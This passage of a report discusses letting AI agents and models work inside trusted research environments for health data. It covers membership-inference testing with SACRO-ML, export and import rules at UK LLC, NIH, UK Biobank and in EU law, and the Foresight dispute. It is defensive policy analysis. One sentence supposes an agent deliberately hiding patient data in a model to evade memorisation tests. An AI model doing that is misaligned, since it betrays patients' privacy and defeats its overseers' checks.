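SACRO-ML, a companion to SACRO, helps a TRE assess these risks. It includes safer versions of some common models, which warn the researcher about risky settings before training. For a decision tree, one such setting is the smallest number of patients allowed at the end of a branch.

Once a model has been trained, SACRO-ML can examine its structure, for example by looking for branches with very few patients or comparing the number of parameters with the number of records. It can also run attacks on the model to test whether someone could infer a missing fact about a person, such as a diagnosis, from the rest of their record, or tell whether a person's record was in the training data. It puts the results in a report for the output checker.

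One of the membership attacks trains many copies of a model, some with a particular patient's record and some without. It then compares how well each group explains the real model's confidence in its prediction for that patient:

likelihood ratio = chance of this confidence if the patient was included ÷ chance of it if the patient was left out.

If those chances are 24% and 3%, the ratio is 8, which is strong evidence that the patient was in the training data.

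An attack with low overall accuracy can still identify the patients at greatest risk. Suppose the operator tests an attack on 1,000 patients from the training data and 1,000 others. The attack correctly identifies 20 stroke patients as members and labels everyone else a non-member. Its overall accuracy is (20 + 1,000) ÷ 2,000 = 51%, barely better than chance, even though all 20 identifications are correct. The checker should therefore look at how many people an attack identifies with few false alarms, as well as its accuracy.

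A test can also overstate the risk. Suppose another attack correctly flags 30% of members and wrongly flags 10% of outsiders. In a test with equal numbers of each, three out of four people it flags are members. In a city of 400,000 people that includes all 8,000 stroke patients in the study, it would flag 2,400 patients and 39,200 others, so it would be right less than 6% of the time. Whether the model is safe to release depends partly on what an attacker already knows about who might be in the study.

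These tests must run inside the TRE and require both the training data and data from similar patients that the model has never used, so the team has to set some patients aside at the start. A model that resists every attack in the package may still be vulnerable to new attacks, and the hospital can't withdraw copies that other people have downloaded. Attacks designed to find accidental memorisation also might not find data that an agent had hidden in the model on purpose.

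### Keeping the model inside

After a model has been tested, someone must still decide how much risk is acceptable. Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson (2025), in *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment*, describe a framework from Swansea University for making that decision. They held workshops with researchers, data owners and members of the public to identify the risks of releasing models and ways to reduce them. They used the workshops and questionnaires to develop methods for assessing each model before release. The Dementias Platform UK Data Portal, a TRE for dementia research, now uses the framework.

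SACRO-ML and the Swansea framework complement each other. The hospital can use a membership attack to find out how often someone could identify a stroke patient, but it still has to judge whether the benefit of sharing the model justifies that risk. Patients and data controllers have a legitimate say in that judgement, which may differ between a simple risk score and a language model trained on letters. Hotchkiss and colleagues support the framework with early feedback from stakeholders, which is better evidence of whether people find it workable than of how much data leakage it prevents.

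The Swansea team also built a secure way to host models, which lets researchers elsewhere test a model on their own patients without exposing the training data. This is useful when a model is too risky to release, or when the rules forbid exporting models at all. The hospital keeps control of the only copy and can switch it off if someone discovers a new attack.

Outsiders can still carry out membership attacks on a hosted model by sending it questions. The hospital can make such attacks harder by limiting the number of questions and returning a broad risk category instead of an exact probability. The extra precision helps an attacker, but a doctor deciding whether to arrange a follow-up visit may need only "high" or "low".

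## Current rules on admitting agents

Before the stroke team can use its agent, it needs three separate permissions: to use the patients' records for its study, to bring a language model into the TRE, and to let that model run code and choose its own next step.

A committee can grant any of these permissions without the others. It could let the team train a small prediction model on the records, which requires no outside model. It could admit a language model that only answers one fixed question about each discharge letter and has no freedom to act. If the agent uses a model the hospital has already installed, the team doesn't need to bring one in but still needs permission to let the agent act.

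Most current rules cover using data and moving models, and hardly any cover agents acting on their own. The rules seem intended mainly to stop researchers from pasting records into ChatGPT or exporting a model that has memorised them.

### UK LLC's change of policy

The UK Longitudinal Linkage Collaboration (UK LLC) changed its policy on outside models within a few months. Under a policy dated 11 December 2025, it accepted requests to bring them in. Applicants had to name the model, link to its repository, and explain how their analysis would stay within the project's scope. They could not take any model out, because its parameters might contain information about participants.

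The current policy (UK LLC, 2026), dated 21 May, keeps the ban on exports and also bars researchers from bringing in pre-trained models, partly trained models, model weights or training materials "under any circumstances". Researchers may still use AI methods inside the TRE, so a team could train a model there from scratch, though not, realistically, a language model good enough to run an agent.

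The ban probably began before 21 May. Another copy of the UK LLC policy has the same wording but is dated 20 April 2025, eight months before the version that accepted requests. The year is most likely a typo, which would mean the ban was in place by 20 April 2026.

UK LLC attributes its caution to public and participant concerns about data security, disclosure, and unfair or biased results. It mentions no incident or failed test. The December version already discussed disclosure at length, so the stated reasons don't fully explain the change. UK LLC expects to relax the rules after consulting its partner studies, data owners and public contributors, but it has set no date and no test that a model would have to pass.

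The policy also changed for projects that already have approval. In December, researchers who wanted to add a model had to consider whether it would change their research questions. Now, adding an AI model requires ethics approval as a "novel or contentious" method and ultimately a new application, even if the research question stays the same.

There is a good case for keeping models out until someone has assessed the risks, since a ban is easy to lift and a breach is permanent. The long-term studies that supply UK LLC's data depend on people taking part for decades, and a study can't replace a participant it has followed since childhood. An operator also can't tell how a model will behave by reading its weights.

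The export ban already addresses the best-understood risk, that a model memorises participants' data. A ban on imports therefore has to be justified by other risks, such as biased results or analysis outside the project's scope. UK LLC could learn about these by testing a few models on invented records. Without such tests, it will have little more evidence at the next review than it has now.

The policy does not mention agents, but in practice it keeps out any agent whose model a researcher would have to import. It does not clearly cover a model that UK LLC itself installed, or code that an agent outside the TRE wrote from a description of the data.

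### A local model in the All of Us workbench

Some researchers already run language models alongside protected data. The All of Us Research Program, a large US health study, gives approved researchers access to its data through a secure cloud platform, the Researcher Workbench. *A Guideline-Grounded Multi-Agent Framework for Personalized Exercise Prescription* (2026) describes FITTER, a system that uses participants' clinical and wearable-device data to write exercise plans. All of FITTER's language-model components, including those that plan queries and review safety, used Qwen3.5-9B.

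The team chose an open-weight model because it could run inside the Workbench, which kept prompts containing participants' data in the approved environment. All of Us restricts exports of participant-level data, so running the model locally helped the team follow the rules. This is the best argument for admitting local models, because researchers want to use language models and have less reason to look for an unsafe one if the TRE offers a safe one.

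The 9-billion-parameter version also fitted in the available memory. The memory limit matters because the same model performed much worse than the best larger ones in Nixon and colleagues' survey tests. Each FITTER component has a specific task, so the project is a better precedent for admitting a model than for letting one choose its own actions.

### What NIH's notice leaves open

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) controls access to large collections of genetic data. NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) prohibits researchers from entering controlled data into public generative AI tools, because that would pass the data to someone NIH has not approved.

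Researchers may train their own generative models on the data if NIH approves that use. NIH treats the trained model, including its parameters, as derived from the data. Researchers may share it only with collaborators who also have approved access, and must not keep it after the project closes. If they need the model for longer, they can apply to renew the project. These terms apply until NIH issues further guidance.

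Neither rule covers an agent that reads the data without learning from them. If it runs on an unmodified open-weight model inside an approved environment, nobody has sent data to a public tool or trained a new model. The notice neither allows nor forbids this use.

NIH's rules are harder to apply to a commercial model on a private connection, because NIH gives "third party tools" as an example of public tools, and a hospital's contract with a cloud provider might not take the provider out of that category. A team should get NIH's answer in writing before it sends any data. If the team fine-tunes a model on controlled data, the limits on sharing and keeping models would cover the fine-tuned version.

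In December 2025, NIH (2025) proposed a broader policy for controlling access to eleven types of human data, including genomes, personal health data and images of the face. Repositories would have to review requests in advance, verify requesters' identities, restrict sharing with certain countries and meet a recognised security standard. These requirements cover who can get the data, but would not specify what software approved researchers may run on it.

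The consultation closed on 18 March 2026, and NIH's *Compiled Public Comments on the Request for Information* (2026) lists 142 responses to the draft. In one, Lucina Uddin of the University of California, Los Angeles, argued that scientists in poorly funded institutions cannot readily meet the security standard. Her objection would apply even more strongly to agents, which need extra monitoring and more output checks.

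### UK Biobank and publicly available models

UK Biobank's undated policy, *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, calls the use of AI in research reasonable and inevitable. It forbids researchers from letting participant-level data enter a publicly available generative model, directly or indirectly. The ban includes posting such data on a searchable website such as GitHub, where an AI developer might collect them.

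Researchers may train models on UK Biobank data and keep the model's design, but must return the parameters to UK Biobank. They may also give the trained model to others, unless it could reproduce participants' data, generate equivalent data or substitute for access to the data. Researchers decide whether a model could do any of these, and the policy requires no specific test. UK Biobank therefore relies on their judgement, much as it relied on their promises about downloads before the April 2026 incident.

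The policy does not address agents working inside UK Biobank's own platform, and its wording fits them badly. Gemma and Qwen are publicly available in the sense that anyone can download them. But when a private copy reads a participant's record, the public version does not change, so nobody else gains access to the data. UK Biobank probably did not mean to ban this use, though a cautious researcher could read the policy that way.

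### Named people in European and UK rules

The European Health Data Space Regulation, in force since March 2025, sets common rules for reusing health data across the European Union. Most of its provisions on research apply from March 2029. Applicants may seek a permit to train or test AI systems, among other purposes, and must do the work in a secure processing environment.

Such an environment may admit only the natural persons (human beings, not companies) named in the permit. Each person needs an individual identity, and the operator must keep access logs for at least a year. Users may download only non-personal data, and only after a review. The European Commission is due to set more detailed technical requirements by March 2027.

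An agent is not a natural person, so the permit cannot list it as a user. It could be considered a tool whose actions belong to the named researcher who started it, or an unlisted user if it has its own account. The first reading seems more sensible, provided the logs still record the agent's actions separately from the researcher's. The Commission could settle this in its technical requirements.

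The government's 2022 policy guidelines for NHS secure data environments in England follow the Five Safes. They require operators to verify users and check outputs, but agents like the one the stroke team wants were not in common use at the time. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection in the UK, has included more specific guidance on agentic AI in its plans for 2026/27 (ICO, 2026).

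| Rules | Using data with AI | Bringing in a model | Letting it act alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK LLC, May 2026 | Allowed with approval; adding AI models later needs a new application | Barred | Not covered |
| NIH notice, March 2025 | Training allowed with NIH's approval | Not covered | Not covered |
| UK Biobank's AI policy | Training allowed | Not covered | Not covered |
| European Health Data Space | Training and testing AI are permitted purposes | No specific rule | No specific rule, but only named people may have access |

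A committee should not treat these gaps as permission, because a data controller who approved a study before anyone mentioned an agent has not agreed to the use of one.

### Whether Foresight's approval was enough

A dispute over an English project called Foresight shows that people can disagree about what an approval covers. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained a generative model on de-identified records from about 57 million people to predict the next event in a patient's medical history. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data included more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types.

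Some of the data came from GP records that NHS England had collected for Covid-19 research. Digital Health News' *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern* (2025) reports that GP leaders said they had not known the records were being used to train an AI model. They asked NHS England to pause the work and refer itself to the ICO. Kamila Hawthorne, chair of the Royal College of GPs, told Pulse that GPs wanted to be sure data wasn't being used "beyond its scope" (*NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*). NHS England paused the project on 29 May 2025.

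Foresight had approval under an agreement between NHS England and a group of universities. The agreement covered a whole programme of Covid research, and a board approved each project within it. In a written answer to Parliament, *NHS*, the health minister Baroness Merron said that each project needed the agreement of both the board and the NHS representative on it (Merron, 2025). Independent advisers had reviewed the overall agreement several times, but she confirmed in a second written answer, *Medical Records*, that they had not reviewed individual projects (Merron, 2025).

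The GPs' advisory group last advised on the agreement in July 2021, nearly four years before the pause. Its members could have supported the programme without imagining this kind of model.

The campaign group medConfidential argues that the approval did not cover Foresight. In its 2025 complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations*, the group said that an emergency agreement had become a general licence to use the data. It also pointed out that when NHS England sent the board's other pending projects to its independent advisers in June 2025, the advisers did not support most of them. This is good evidence that the two processes applied different standards, though it does not show what the advisers would have decided about Foresight.

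The researchers base their case on the value of national data and the controls around them. Lead researcher Chris Tomlinson said in the NIHR UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Groundbreaking AI trained on de-identified patient data to predict healthcare needs* that a model meant to help all patients must be trained on data from all kinds of patients. Research often leaves out minority groups and people with rare diseases, and a smaller dataset may contain too few of them. The data and the model stayed inside NHS England's environment, and the companies that supplied the computing could not see either. Members of the public helped review the project.

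The researchers also say they kept to Covid research. Their August 2026 preprint, as quoted in medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, says they tested predictions of "direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes". They had not asked to export any results when the project stopped. medConfidential says early publicity barely mentioned the Covid limit. But Digital Health News' *Researchers pilot AI model to predict future health outcomes* stated it plainly at the launch, and so did a team member's slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025). NHS England's case study, though, lists uses beyond Covid among the team's aims.

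The ICO's conclusions about Foresight are hard to establish. In *IC-421499-H9Y4* (2025), the ICO says it withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the project. According to medConfidential, which is on one side of the dispute, the ICO accepted that Foresight was a Covid project and found that NHS England, not HDR UK, was the data controller.

Much of the disagreement comes from approving a general-purpose model for a limited purpose. An ordinary study of heart attacks after Covid produces findings only on that subject, but a model trained on 40,000 types of event can predict many other things, so its purpose depends on what people later ask it to do. The word "indirect" makes the boundary even less clear, because the pandemic affected almost every part of the health service. UK LLC had warned in its December policy that generative models can predict outcomes far outside a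 project's approved questions.

Foresight was not an agent, and the stroke team's agent would not normally learn from the records it reads. If it only cleans the three tables that the team would otherwise clean by hand, the work serves the same purpose as before. But Amara could also ask it to predict deaths or search the letters for signs of alcohol use, without installing anything new, so the approval should list the agent's tasks as well as the study's question.

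A fresh review would take time, but that is better than a dispute after the work has begun. The Foresight model had an approval, but the doctors who had supplied some of the data did not know about it. NHS England paused the model, and more than a year later medConfidential reported that it was still paused.

### No exemption for AI projects

*Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the group medConfidential, argues that AI projects should follow the same rules as other projects. The group objects to organisations using AI as a reason to skip reviews, ignore patients' choices or publicise unchecked results, but it does not oppose ambitious research in TREs.

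It also proposes that, instead of exporting large models, researchers test them in the TRE where they built them and release what they learned. Its example is the RECOVERY trial, which showed that dexamethasone helped certain Covid patients. Other scientists can examine and challenge a finding like that, but they can't tell whether a model contains patients' data by reading several gigabytes of parameters.

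This argument about exports is persuasive, and a committee can apply it without knowing much about AI, but it is less complete as a policy on agents. On the usual application form, researchers state who they are, what data they need and how the public will benefit. A committee could therefore approve an agent without asking what it would do. Treating AI projects equally means holding them to the same standard, and the committee may need more information to do that.

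medConfidential makes many harsh accusations about the motives of Foresight's leaders, which its evidence does not establish. The stronger parts of its case are the ones that official documents support, such as the lack of independent review for individual projects.

### What 22 people in Birmingham said

There is little evidence about what the public would accept. DARE UK ran three workshops in autumn 2025 with 22 people in Balsall Heath, Birmingham. *A pilot public dialogue* (2026) reports that the participants were optimistic about the benefits of AI trained on sensitive data, but wanted rigorous privacy protection, representative training data and clearer consent. They were concerned about commercial involvement, and wanted the Five Safes and the law to keep up with the particular problems that AI creates.

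DARE UK adds in its own summary that participants wanted enough human involvement and considered effective oversight critical to trust. This is some support for having a person approve an agent's more serious actions, though "human involvement" could mean many things.

The 22 participants came from one area and cannot represent the country, and DARE UK did not claim that they could. It mainly wanted to learn how to discuss the subject with people who knew little about it. Waind, Porter and Kashef report in *Let's talk AI* that participants knew little about data research and AI beforehand. The conversation often drifted to ChatGPT and similar tools, so some of the concerns may be about those tools rather than the technology under discussion.

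The workshops also concerned AI trained on sensitive data. A person might accept a model that learns from a million records but dislike an agent that opens their own discharge letter, or the other way round. DARE UK planned a wider dialogue across the UK during 2026. That dialogue would be more useful to access committees if it covered agents separately and included an example of what an agent would read and do.

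### Questions for an access committee

A standard application states who will use the data and why. If the applicants want to use an agent, the committee also needs to know how it will work. The table shows answers the stroke team might give.

| Question | A possible answer from the stroke team |
|---|---|
| Which tasks will the agent do, and what would need a new application? | It will clean three tables. Reading letters or predicting a different outcome would need a new application. |
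| Which model, instructions and tools will it use, and who approves changes? | Gemma 4 31B with a fixed set of tools. The operator approves any replacement. |
| Where will the text it reads go, and who can see it later? | To a model in the workspace. The stroke team can read the transcripts, and the operator deletes them after 90 days. |
| Which services can it reach, and what can those services reach? | Five services, none with a route to the internet or to another project. The operator tested this last week. |
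| What can it do before a person looks? | Edit its own files and run jobs of up to ten minutes. |
| What evidence is there that it can do this work? | It cleaned 500 invented records with known faults, and a statistician checked the code. |
| Who is responsible if it goes wrong, and who can stop it? | Amara for the task, the operator for access. Anyone on duty can stop it. |
| How many results will it produce, and who will check them? | At most 100 tables over the whole project, which two trained checkers have time to review. |
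| What will remain when the project ends? | Approved tables and code. The team will not train or keep a model. |
| Do the people who supplied the data know about the agent? | The hospital's data controller and patient panel have seen the plan, and the public project register mentions the agent. |

Committee members don't need to be able to judge every technical answer. The operator should itself confirm which services the agent can reach, because applicants may know only what their workspace looks like from inside. The committee is better placed to decide whether the tasks match the study's purpose and whether patients would be surprised.

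The committee should look closely at vague answers. "The agent will assist with analysis" would cover almost anything, including work nobody has reviewed, and "The model is secure" leaves out who can read the prompts. An applicant who can't yet name the model should get a decision on the data first and return when there is a specific agent to assess.

The committee can also approve the three permissions at different times. The stroke team could start work with human analysts while the operator tests a model on invented records. The team could then use the model to suggest code that Amara runs herself, and later ask the committee to let the agent run code on its own. If the committee refused, the study could still go ahead.
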